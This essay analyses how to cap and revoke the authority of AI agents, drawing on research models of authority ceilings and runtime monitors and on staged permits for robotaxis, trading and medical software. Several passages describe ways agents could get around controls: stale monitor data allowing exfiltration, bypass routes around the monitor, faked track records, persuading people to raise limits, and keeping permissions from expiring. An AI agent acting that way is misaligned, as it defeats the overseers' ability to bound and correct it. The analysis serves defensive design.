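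That reasoning applies to delays in releasing models. Limiting American labs' computing or their use of AI in research would shrink their lead, according to the same analysis, but probably not eliminate it. If the estimates are roughly right, caution would set American labs back less than companies and governments often assume. But the estimates depend on how much Chinese labs learn from American releases, which is hard to measure from outside.

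### Telling a changed norm from a changed practice

A practice changes when people start doing something differently. A norm changes when they no longer think the new way needs a reason. Suppose the purchasing manager stops reviewing small orders during a busy month. If she starts again when the month is over, only her practice changed, and only for a while. Several observations would suggest that the norm had changed too:

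- The manager has to justify reviewing an order, whereas before she had to justify skipping one.
- The busy month ends, and nobody suggests bringing the reviews back.
- The log shows fewer exceptions while just as many orders go out unreviewed, because staff have stopped thinking of them as exceptions.
- The agent nearly pays a fraudulent supplier, and people treat it as a routine glitch instead of investigating.

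Norms can also become stricter. Under OpenAI's August rules, if its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the opposite of NASA's position before *Challenger*. The norm will weaken, even if the written rule stays the same, if staff regularly let flagged activity run past the 30 minutes without that proof when a release is days away.

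Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on changes to companies' published safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance. OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 mostly followed incidents and test results, which suggests learning.

The test is more informative about the decision to lift a restriction, because a company under pressure may tighten its rules after a scandal and quietly relax them later. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. That timing could reflect competition, or OpenAI may have finished its safeguards that week. It would be easier to tell which if companies published their conditions for lifting a restriction when they imposed it.

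Anthropic will soon face such a decision. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so by his own account they aren't yet a settled norm. He has also said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. If Anthropic did so while a rival was releasing a stronger model, that would be good evidence that its standard had changed. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will need someone independent to confirm that the security work was finished. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies have agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December.

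## Can an agent earn authority without moving its upper limit?

The purchasing agent's limit grew from $500 to $4,657 because the manufacturer treated each good quarter as a reason to raise it again. The manufacturer could instead let the agent's record affect its current authority but not its maximum. Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this idea formally in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, which concerns agents that change by storing memories, gaining tools or handing work to other agents after someone has authorised them.

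In their model, a grant of authority has these parts:

- The ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under the grant, such as placing certain kinds of order.
- The active authority, P, is the part of B that the agent can use now. The grant sets its starting level.
- The "transition envelope" is a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive, such as a new entry in the agent's memory.

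The software running the agent can propose a new active authority at any time. A reduction takes effect at once, but an increase needs whatever evidence the grant specifies. In both cases, a monitor outside the agent's control applies the rule

P = P_proposed ∩ B,

where ∩ keeps only what the two sets have in common.

Suppose B allows orders up to $500 from listed suppliers, and the agent starts with a limit of $200. After a run of clean orders, the software proposes a limit of $400, which takes effect. After a longer run it proposes $2,000, but the rule caps the limit at $500. If it proposes a $300 limit for orders from any supplier, the agent can spend up to $300 per order, but still only with listed suppliers. Only a new grant from the manufacturer can replace B.

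### The proof that effects stay within the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove a result they call non-amplification: under certain assumptions, no change to the agent lets it cause effects outside the ceiling. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor expects from an action a, and Eff(a) the effects that the action really has. For every action the monitor allows,

Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B,

where ⊆ means "lies within". The real effects lie within the expected ones if the monitor never underestimates an action. The expected effects lie within P because the monitor refuses any action for which they don't. P lies within B because of the rule above. If the agent can't cause any protected effect without going through the monitor, all such effects lie within B.

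The proof is short, and almost everything depends on its assumptions. For the purchasing agent, they are:

- Every protected action passes through the monitor. If the agent also has a login for a supplier's website, it can order there and the $500 limit won't apply.
- The monitor judges effects correctly, or errs on the side of caution. An order listed at $480 that adds $90 for delivery really costs $570.
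- Delegated authority stays within the ceiling. A subagent can't receive a permission that the purchasing agent doesn't have.
- The agent can't alter the monitor, its stored limits or its log.

Zhang and Zhang show how badly the guarantee fails if the monitor's information is out of date. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to run tests but not to send data over the network. Its software then loads a network tool without updating the monitor. The agent runs an ordinary test whose output goes to an outside server, and the monitor allows it because it still classifies the test as local. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, even though the monitor applies its rules correctly every time.

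Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a payment protocol meant to avoid this kind of mistake. The recommended setup reads the recipient and amount from the payment itself, instead of trusting what the agent declares, and sends any payment it can't interpret to a human. Wang concedes that the guarantee fails if the agent can access the signing functions directly. The protocol has been implemented in software with 208 tests, but Wang only hypothesises that it blocks at least 90% of unauthorised transactions, and proposes an evaluation to test this.

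Even if every assumption holds, an order within B may still be a bad one. B also doesn't limit how many orders the agent places, so a grant needs a separate budget. In Zhang and Zhang's detailed model, that budget is a maximum number of protected actions. If the maximum is 40 orders of up to $500 each, the manufacturer risks at most $20,000.

That figure may not hold if the agent delegates. The model compares each subagent's budget with its parent's, but doesn't add the subagents' budgets together. If the purchasing agent gives five subagents a budget of 40 orders each, they can place 200 orders worth $100,000 while each stays within its own limits. The combined spending limit suggested earlier would prevent this.

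Zhang and Zhang also acknowledge that their proof doesn't rule out information leaks, because reading a confidential price list and emailing a supplier could each lie within B.

### When a change suspends the grant

The ceiling limits what the agent can do, but the manufacturer also needs to know whether this is still the agent it agreed to trust. Suppose the grant remains valid when the agent's stored prices are updated, but not when the agent gets a new tool. An engineer gives the agent a tool for ordering through an online marketplace. Its orders are still under $500 and go to listed suppliers, so its authority remains within B. The monitor still suspends the grant before the next order, because the manufacturer never assessed an agent with that tool.

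| Event | Within the ceiling? | Change on the permitted list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software proposes a $2,000 limit | No | The agent hasn't changed | The limit becomes $500 |
| The agent stores new prices | Yes | Yes | The grant continues |
| The agent gains a marketplace tool | Yes | No | The monitor suspends the grant |
| The agent gains the tool and the software proposes $2,000 | No | No | The monitor suspends the grant |

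A suspension is sensible here because the agent earned its clean record without the new tool. The same reasoning applies if the developer replaces the underlying model. An agent may also keep the same model, tools and memory but move from drafting orders to sending them, which makes its mistakes harder to undo. A company that watched only for new tools would miss this change.

It is hard to decide which changes to permit. If the list excludes model updates and the developer updates the model every month, the manufacturer has to renew the grant twelve times a year, and whoever renews it may soon stop looking closely. A looser list would require fewer renewals but might let an important change through. Developers can also change a model without telling customers, and then the monitor may have nothing to detect.

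Harmless changes can also combine into a harmful one. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a new software component and a settings change that together open a network connection, even though the list permits each one separately. They call this the main open problem in their model. They also haven't measured how often real agents outgrow their grants, or how often a monitor would suspend one unnecessarily.

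### Why the agent's own record shouldn't raise the ceiling

Suppose the manufacturer raises the agent's limit in stages instead of fixing it. The limit starts at $500, rises to $2,000 after 300 clean orders, and is removed after another 300. A fraudster who had taken control of the agent could have it place 600 honest orders and then a ruinous one. So even on the first day, when the limit is $500, the manufacturer has no guaranteed maximum loss. Zhang and Zhang prove more generally that if an agent can meet every condition for promotion through its own conduct, the system guarantees only the highest limit.

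The result changes if the agent can't satisfy one of the conditions by itself. If the $2,000 limit also requires the finance department to match past orders against bank statements, the guaranteed limit stays at $500 until finance has done so. The check has to be independent, because if finance relies on a report written by the agent, the agent can satisfy that condition too.

Even a weak record may help the manufacturer choose a limit below the ceiling, such as $200 or $400. If the record turns out to be false, the limit still cannot exceed the $500 the manufacturer has already accepted. Evidence used this way only has to be right often enough to be worth using, but it would have to withstand attempts to fake it if it could raise the ceiling.

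Tomašev and colleagues give an agent's reputation a larger role. In their framework, low-trust agents face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. They recognise that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. One of their remedies is to replace a single score with signed credentials for particular skills, so a credential for reordering bolts wouldn't count towards negotiating a contract. That would make reputation better evidence, but a mistaken credential could still raise the manufacturer's maximum possible loss unless a fixed ceiling limits that loss.

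Companies promote employees based on records the employees helped write. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that this works partly because employees have professional obligations and can lose their jobs or reputations, while agents don't respond to such pressures as people do. Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic and expect agents to behave reliably because a damaged reputation would reduce their future earnings. That incentive could well work on the company that operates an agent, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster who controls the agent for one afternoon and doesn't care what it earns later.

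*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, proposes a rule that weighs trust against risk. The system scores its trust in the agent's information and plans, then divides that score by the risk of the action. If the result is above a high threshold, the agent acts alone. If it is below a low threshold, the system blocks the action. A human decides the cases in between.

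With invented thresholds of 2 and 1, a $2,000 order with a risk of 0.4 goes to a human when the trust score is 0.5, because the ratio is 1.25. At a trust score of 0.9, the ratio is 2.25 and the agent places the order itself. This rule can account for things that a dollar limit does not, such as a price from an unverified website. But anyone who can inflate the trust score can also widen the agent's authority. The manufacturer could avoid that by using the ratio only for orders already within B.

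Shi and colleagues correctly point out that no program can work out in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will attempt something forbidden. They conclude that fixed permissions can't govern agents, but a monitor can refuse a $2,000 order without having predicted it. Their criticism has more force for actions inside the limit. For example, the same permission to read email lets an agent summarise a meeting or search for password-reset links.

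### Authority that expires

Active authority can still rise to a fixed ceiling. Once the agent has produced the evidence for a $500 limit, that evidence remains, and nothing prompts the software to propose a lower limit. Zhang and Zhang therefore expect active authority to drift up to the ceiling and stay there unless something makes it lapse. They suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set time.

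Suppose the agent needs its $500 limit for one week in each 13-week quarter, and $200 is enough for the rest. If the higher limit never expires, the agent has it all the time. If it expires two weeks after the agent last needed it, the agent has it for three weeks in 13. A fraudster who broke in at a random moment would then have a 23% chance of finding the higher limit in place.

A patient fraudster could wait, or have the agent earn the higher limit again. Expiry therefore reduces the manufacturer's average exposure but leaves the worst case at $500. An agent could also keep a permission from expiring by using it unnecessarily, so the manufacturer should look for large orders just before a limit expires.

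For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues propose permissions that last only as long as the task. They also propose a "circuit breaker" that would cancel an agent's active permissions, and any it had passed on, if its reputation suddenly fell or a monitor detected suspicious behavior. Their paper is conceptual, and they don't test either proposal.

### Authority that contracts and recovers

Two papers from November 2026 test software that reduces an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority weakens. Shajari's system distinguishes whether evidence is genuine from whether it applies to present conditions. If steel prices double in a week, a clean purchasing record from a year of stable prices is still genuine, but it is much less useful for predicting how the agent will buy.

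Shajari tested the idea on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy in force let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000. When Shajari changed the market from a normal state to an unfamiliar one, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could no longer trade live, only propose practice trades for a human to approve. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard, which was irrelevant to the agent's authority, had no effect.

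The prototype also handled out-of-date approvals. Each approval carried a version number for the agent's authority at that moment. After the agent's authority was cut, the system rejected an order it had approved under the earlier version, and the order never reached the simulated broker. This would help a manufacturer whose orders wait in a queue, because an order approved in the morning might exceed the limit by the afternoon. But the check can't recall an order that an outside supplier has already accepted.

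In another test, Shajari gave two policies the same evidence about a market change. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000. So how much authority an agent should have depends on both the evidence and how much risk the policy's writer decides to accept.

These tests show that the software follows its rules in one simulated setting. Shajari changed the market conditions directly, so the tests don't show whether a monitor would notice a real disruption in time. The tests also restored authority that the agent had held before. Shajari describes how an agent might progress from practice to wider authority, using evidence from sources that the agent doesn't control, but didn't test this. The tests also didn't cover cuts based on the agent's own behavior, or authority passed to other agents.

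Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a policy that is slow to raise authority and quick to cut it. It calculates a readiness score from trust T, stability S and risk R:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R.

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. To rise a level, an agent needs three consecutive scores that exceed the next threshold by at least 0.05. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval, the policy immediately lowers the agent to the level that matches its new score.

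They ran the policy on 100 simulated histories, each with a 20-interval period in which conditions got worse. They compared it with a fixed level and with a symmetric policy that requires three consecutive readings to move in either direction. The table shows the average number of those 20 intervals in which the agent had more authority than its score supported.

| How conditions got worse | Fast-cutting policy | Symmetric policy | Fixed level |
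|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

The fast-cutting policy worked very well when conditions collapsed at once, but it was little different from never cutting authority when they declined gradually, because it reacts only to the size of a single drop. An agent whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.15 in one interval goes from level 3 to level 0. If the score instead falls by 0.09 in each of five intervals, it also ends at 0.15, but the agent stays at level 3. Because an agent may keep the level it held before, two agents with the same current score can have different levels of authority.

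Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a rule that cuts authority when the score is low, even if it fell slowly, but they haven't tested it. Their simulation had no real AI agent, and the six levels carried no permissions. The result is still a useful warning for the manufacturer, because an agent that gets slightly worse with each price change or model update might never set off an alarm triggered only by sudden failures. Comparing the agent's error rate with a fixed standard, such as the 2% of returns and disputes suggested earlier, would catch a slow decline.

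### What happens when a person raises the ceiling?

Under any of these designs, the manufacturer can still issue a higher ceiling for the same reason it would have raised an ordinary limit. Zhang and Zhang's proof bounds an agent's effects by whatever ceilings people have issued, so it would still hold if ten new grants took the limit to $4,657. A clean record can't raise the ceiling automatically, but the purchasing manager could receive that record with the agent's written recommendation to raise it. The proof covers only what the agent can do through the monitor, so it doesn't rule out the agent persuading someone to sign a new grant.

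Someone still has to decide whether to change a fixed ceiling. Under Wang's protocol, raising a spending limit or widening an agent's scope requires the owner's biometric confirmation. The agent can request the change but can't make it. This should stop a hijacked agent from raising its own limit, though the protocol doesn't test whether the owner has a good reason for approving the change.

Approval fatigue should matter less here than it does for individual orders, because ten decisions in two and a half years leave far more time for thought than fifty a day. The greater danger is that the manager compares each proposal only with the previous limit and relies on evidence from the agent. The manufacturer could give the decision to its finance department and require a record of large orders that employees had supervised. It could also make each increase expire after a year, returning the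 limit to $500 unless someone argued for keeping it higher. These papers don't test whether such rules change what people decide, and the yearly renewal could become a formality.

If raising the ceiling is a lot of trouble, people may set it too high at the start. With a budget of 40 orders, a $5,000 ceiling would put $200,000 at risk instead of $20,000, and the agent could reach that ceiling using evidence it had produced itself. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing B.

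One way to set the ceiling is to start from the total loss the manufacturer could bear if every order went wrong. If that is $20,000 over a 40-order grant, the ceiling is $500 per order. The agent's clean record makes such a loss less likely, but doesn't increase the loss the manufacturer could bear. To justify a higher ceiling on this basis, the manager would have to show that the manufacturer can afford to lose more or could recover more of the money.

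In the meantime, the manufacturer can keep the larger orders by having a person approve each one. In the earlier example, that review was worth more than it cost.

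## What have staged permits in other fields achieved?

So far, the evidence for capping an agent's authority comes mostly from proofs and simulations, but some industries have used similar limits for years. California licenses driverless cars in stages. US brokers must check automated trades before they reach the market, and the FDA can approve some changes to software in advance. These systems weren't built for general-purpose AI agents, but companies and regulators have had to apply them under commercial pressure.

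### California's stages for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and running a commercial service. It has allowed driverless cars since 2018, but the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the original rules set no minimum mileage for moving from one permit to the next. The new rules require a company to complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

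Fifty thousand miles is too short a distance to tell much about serious crashes. If a company drove that far without one, the rule of three would show only that its rate is below about one in 17,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock, of RAND, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. California's rule also counts all test miles, including those on which something went wrong. The rule ensures that a company has some experience, but the DMV needs other evidence of safety.

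Much of that evidence comes in a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV approves a complete application if the company's testing convinces the department that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The approval rule doesn't define an unreasonable crash rate, so officials must judge what is acceptable. They may consult outside experts, but the company supplies most of the evidence, under penalty of perjury.

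A company with a commercial permit must apply again before it makes any of seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours
- a new vehicle model
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one

Most cars then need another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that companies may have to allow for this delay when they plan changes.

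The speed rule measures increases from the speed approved in the permit. A company approved for 45 mph could raise its top speed to 55 without applying, but a second increase of 10 mph would need approval because 65 is 20 above the permitted speed. Measuring from the last approved level would also have caught the purchasing agent's repeated 25% raises. The method is limited, though, because the baseline moves to 65 mph once the DMV approves that speed.

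A new version of the driving software isn't on the list unless it makes one of the seven changes. The rules require companies to update the software when an update is needed for safety. The permit therefore controls where and when the cars drive much more closely than it controls the software that drives them. It doesn't expire, but the DMV can suspend or revoke it, and the company can give it up.

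Until 2026, companies had to report less to the DMV once they reached the commercial stage. According to the Assembly's paper, they reported crashes and system disengagements to the DMV while testing, but did not have to for cars in commercial service. Federal rules still required crash reports for those cars. The DMV learned about cars stuck in traffic only from social media and the news. The new rules extend crash reports to commercial fleets and require companies to report stranded cars, system failures and total mileage.

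### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had both driverless permits by 2023. In August that year, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, let it expand to round-the-clock commercial service. San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to its *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

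Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit, but it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet instead. That reduced the number of dangerous situations the cars would encounter, but not the chance that a car would handle one badly.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph.

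The DMV says the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop, and that Cruise didn't mention the second movement. Officials learned about that movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise denied withholding footage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023).

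On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended both driverless permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the cars' performance and the misrepresentation of safety information among the reasons. The crash happened under the commercial permit, but the DMV reasoned that test cars might react the same way. It let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without one, and General Motors later stopped funding it.

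The DMV took away a large company's commercial authority 22 days after the crash. But it acted only after someone was badly hurt, and after a series of warnings. If the DMV had relied on the company's account, it might not have learned the most important fact. The manufacturer runs the same risk if it relies on its purchasing agent's reports.

### Waymo and the freeway ban

The 2026 rules let the DMV shrink a company's fleet, restrict where and when it drives, or require a safety driver in each car again. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard". The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force until the hearing.

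The DMV used this power against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the history. Waymo had begun freeway service in November 2025. In spring 2026, some of its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, so the company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. By September it was expanding freeway service again, to Austin.

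On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo says the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so the DMV acted on near misses. Waymo's service on city streets, which provides over half a million trips a week across its markets, continued. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also stopped commercial freeway rides in the other states where it offered them.

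The ban also exposed a weakness in how companies regain authority. According to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections for similar incidents in May. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. That evidence will be more convincing if it includes road layouts Waymo didn't use to develop its corrections, since a car could pass a replay of the May incidents and still fail at a new road closure.

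The two state regulators again moved in different directions. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026) reports that the company could more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Three months later, the DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on the freeways that connect much of that area.

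It's hard to tell how much safer the permits have made driverless cars. Waymo estimates that its cars have 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury, based on more than 220 million driverless miles. That estimate is the company's own, and it doesn't separate the effect of regulation from that of good engineering. The Assembly's paper lists 1,352 reported crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but those totals can't show which state's rules work better without the mileage in each state.

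### Automated trading and the Market Access Rule

In American share trading, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the brokers whose connections trading programs use to reach an exchange, rather than licensing each program. It does this through its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the market under the broker's name without checking them first.

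The rule requires a broker's systems to check orders before they enter the market. They must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or similarity to earlier orders. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

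A program can therefore make thousands of trades without anyone approving them, as long as the orders stay within the limits. If the program causes problems, the broker can cut it off at once, without waiting for a regulator. The SEC can penalise a broker whose controls are inadequate, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

That happened at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, about a year after brokers had to start complying. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new software in late July 2012 missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. That server still contained an old trading function, unused since 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched it on.

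When the market opened on 1 August, the old function began sending orders and didn't register that they had already been filled. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several safeguards, but none of them stopped the trading:

- The firm checked customers' orders when they arrived, but had no adequate check on what the servers then sent to the market.
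- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. Nothing blocked new orders when the account passed it, and Knight ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion.
- Staff watched the firm's positions on a screen that gave no automatic alerts.
- Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

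Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. Knight had no written procedure for responding to such incidents. Reverting to an earlier version is a natural way to withdraw a program's authority, but it is safe only if someone has checked what that version will do.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC also faulted the firm's annual review and its chief executive's certification. The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a much stronger reason than the law did to make its controls work. The case shows that the prospect of an expensive failure doesn't guarantee good controls. A working version of the check that the rule required would have stopped the orders early, so the case doesn't show that the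 rule is useless. It also doesn't show how many similar failures the rule has prevented, because blocked orders are rarely reported.

The manufacturer can apply the lesson with a simple test. Its purchasing agent's $500 limit may appear in a policy document, a settings page and the bank's records. To find out whether the limit works, someone should try to place a $501 order through each route the agent can use. They should repeat the test after every software change, because Knight's failure began with an update.

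### Medical software and changes approved in advance

California's permit mostly leaves software updates to the company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, supervises updates more closely. A company that significantly changes an approved device normally has to submit it for review again, which suits hip implants better than software that could improve every few months.

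In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" as part of a device's original review. The FDA's guidance for software that uses AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three things:

1. A description of the specific changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, including the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and the results a new version must achieve before release.
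3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and in combination.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans and misses 8% of strokes. Its plan might let the company retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version misses no more than 8% of strokes in a set of scans kept aside for testing. The company could then release each version that passed without seeking approval again. To have the program flag tumours as well, the company would need a new review, because a plan can't extend what the device is for.

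The 8% standard should stay fixed. If the company compared each version only with the one before it, small declines could add up, as the purchasing agent's 25% raises did.

A company that makes a significant change outside its plan without a new review is breaking the law, and the FDA can go to court to stop sales or have the products seized. The FDA can also order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious harm. The plans show that a regulator can write such a permission, but they are quite new, and there seems to be little evidence yet on whether patients fare better or worse with devices that have them.

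### Which features suit AI agents?

The table compares the three systems.

| | Driverless cars in California | Automated share trading | Medical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company show? | Test miles and a safety case | Effective controls on orders; no advance approval of each program | That the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale, and that planned changes will keep it so |
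| Who decides? | The DMV, and the Utilities Commission for passenger services | The broker, under the SEC's rule | The FDA |
| What triggers a new review? | Seven kinds of change, or a safety problem | The calendar, at least once a year | A significant change outside the plan |
| How does permission end? | The DMV restricts, suspends or revokes it | The broker blocks the orders | Recall, court action or withdrawal of approval |

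The trading rule suits agents best, because a broker can enforce a limit without knowing a program's goal. A bank or payment provider could do the same for an agent by capping its total spending and rejecting orders that look like duplicates. This is a commercial version of the technical ceiling discussed earlier, and it wouldn't stop information leaks either.

The Market Access Rule makes brokers responsible for checking their customers' orders. Banks don't yet take similar responsibility for their customers' AI agents, and several have rewritten their terms to leave customers responsible for what those agents do.

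Partial restrictions can also be applied to AI agents if their permissions can be removed one at a time. The DMV could ban driving on freeways and still allow it on city streets. The manufacturer could likewise stop its agent from dealing with new suppliers but let it keep reordering bolts from old ones. If an agent works through an employee's login, however, the only way to restrict it may be to shut it out completely.

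Companies that use AI agents could also copy California's emergency rules for robotaxis. The state's DMV requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and to order their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's request. A supplier who receives an absurd order from a manufacturer's agent at midnight has no comparable way to stop the agent. The manufacturer could give suppliers a phone number for someone who can suspend it.

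Change control plans would help with frequent model updates. If the developer replaces the model every month, the manufacturer could test each new version on 300 saved orders, including some the agent should refuse, and renew the agent's authority only if it handles them all correctly. The agent's original record of 300 clean orders met the same standard.

This works because the purchasing agent has one job. If a general-purpose agent did 40 kinds of work and each needed 300 test cases, every update would require 12,000, and the tests would still miss any new kind of work. A medical device has a stated use and a robotaxi has a map and a list of road types, but a general-purpose agent often has no such limits. A regulator would therefore struggle to say which new tasks fall outside its permit. A company can solve part of this problem by giving the agent a narrower job, but it then loses some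 of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

Agents' mistakes are also harder for outsiders to see. Passengers, construction workers and police officers can notice a car in the wrong lane, and videos of one Waymo incident spread within days. If an agent pays a supplier 20% too much, the only other party who knows may be the supplier, who has no reason to complain. A licensing system for agents would therefore depend more on records kept by someone other than the agent's operator.

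The largest difference is that usually no single body licenses agents. The DMV can take a company's whole fleet off California's roads with one order. An agent may run on one company's model inside another company's product, on a third company's servers, for a customer in a different country. The developer can cut off the model, the deployer can remove permissions, and a bank can block payments, but each controls only part of what the agent does. Even with robotaxis, two regulators in the same state have twice reached conflicting decisions within a few months.

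Within a company, one department can act as the licensing body. The manufacturer's finance department could set the stages, decide what the agent must show at each one, and suspend its permissions after a bad month. But finance answers to the same executives who want the savings, a conflict of interest similar to the one at Boeing, whose own employees did the certification work on the 737 MAX.

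## Which company rules and laws can limit an agent's growing authority?

The manufacturer's finance department can suspend the purchasing agent only if the manufacturer gives it that power, and few outside rules would require the manufacturer to do so. Most company policies and laws on advanced AI apply to developers, and they usually call for a review when a model is new or more capable. But deployers grant most permissions, and they can keep expanding those permissions while the model stays the same.

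The table compares the main rules, as they stood in December 2026, on five questions. Accumulated authority means everything an agent is already allowed to do, as opposed to the latest permission someone wants to add.

| Rule, and whom it covers | What triggers a review? | Who decides? | Does it count accumulated authority? | Can someone withdraw authority? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
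| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (developer) | Three to six months passing, or a much riskier model | The chief executive and a designated officer | Partly | Yes, Anthropic | No |
| Claude's constitution (developer) | Growing trust, with no set test | Anthropic | No | Yes, unless the grant is irrevocable | No |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges (developers) | Nothing specific; evaluators work inside the company | The company | Only if evaluators look for it | Not the evaluators | No |
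| White House accord (developers) | Internal and external audits | A committee of the company's board | No | The committee can enforce fixes | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (developers) | A new model or a serious incident | The developer, which reports to the state | No | No, but the state can seek fines | Yes, in New York from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (providers and deployers) | A "substantial modification" | Usually the provider | Indirectly | Yes, the human overseer or a regulator | Yes, from December 2027 |
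| Anthropic's usage policy (deployers) | A high-risk use | A person at the deployer | No | Yes, that person or Anthropic | By contract |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (deployers) | Checkpoints the deployer chooses | The deployer | Partly | Yes, the deployer | No |

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to assess an agent's existing permissions as a whole. The two that come closest, from Anthropic and Singapore, are voluntary.

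### Anthropic's policy and the pause it dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system that already has this capacity could cross the threshold just by gaining access. The policy also requires Anthropic's risk reports to cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Unlike most rules for developers, both of these depend on how the company uses a model.

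But the policy doesn't define how much access is "extensive", and the threshold covers only sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely. A purchasing agent could drain the manufacturer's account and still be far below that threshold.

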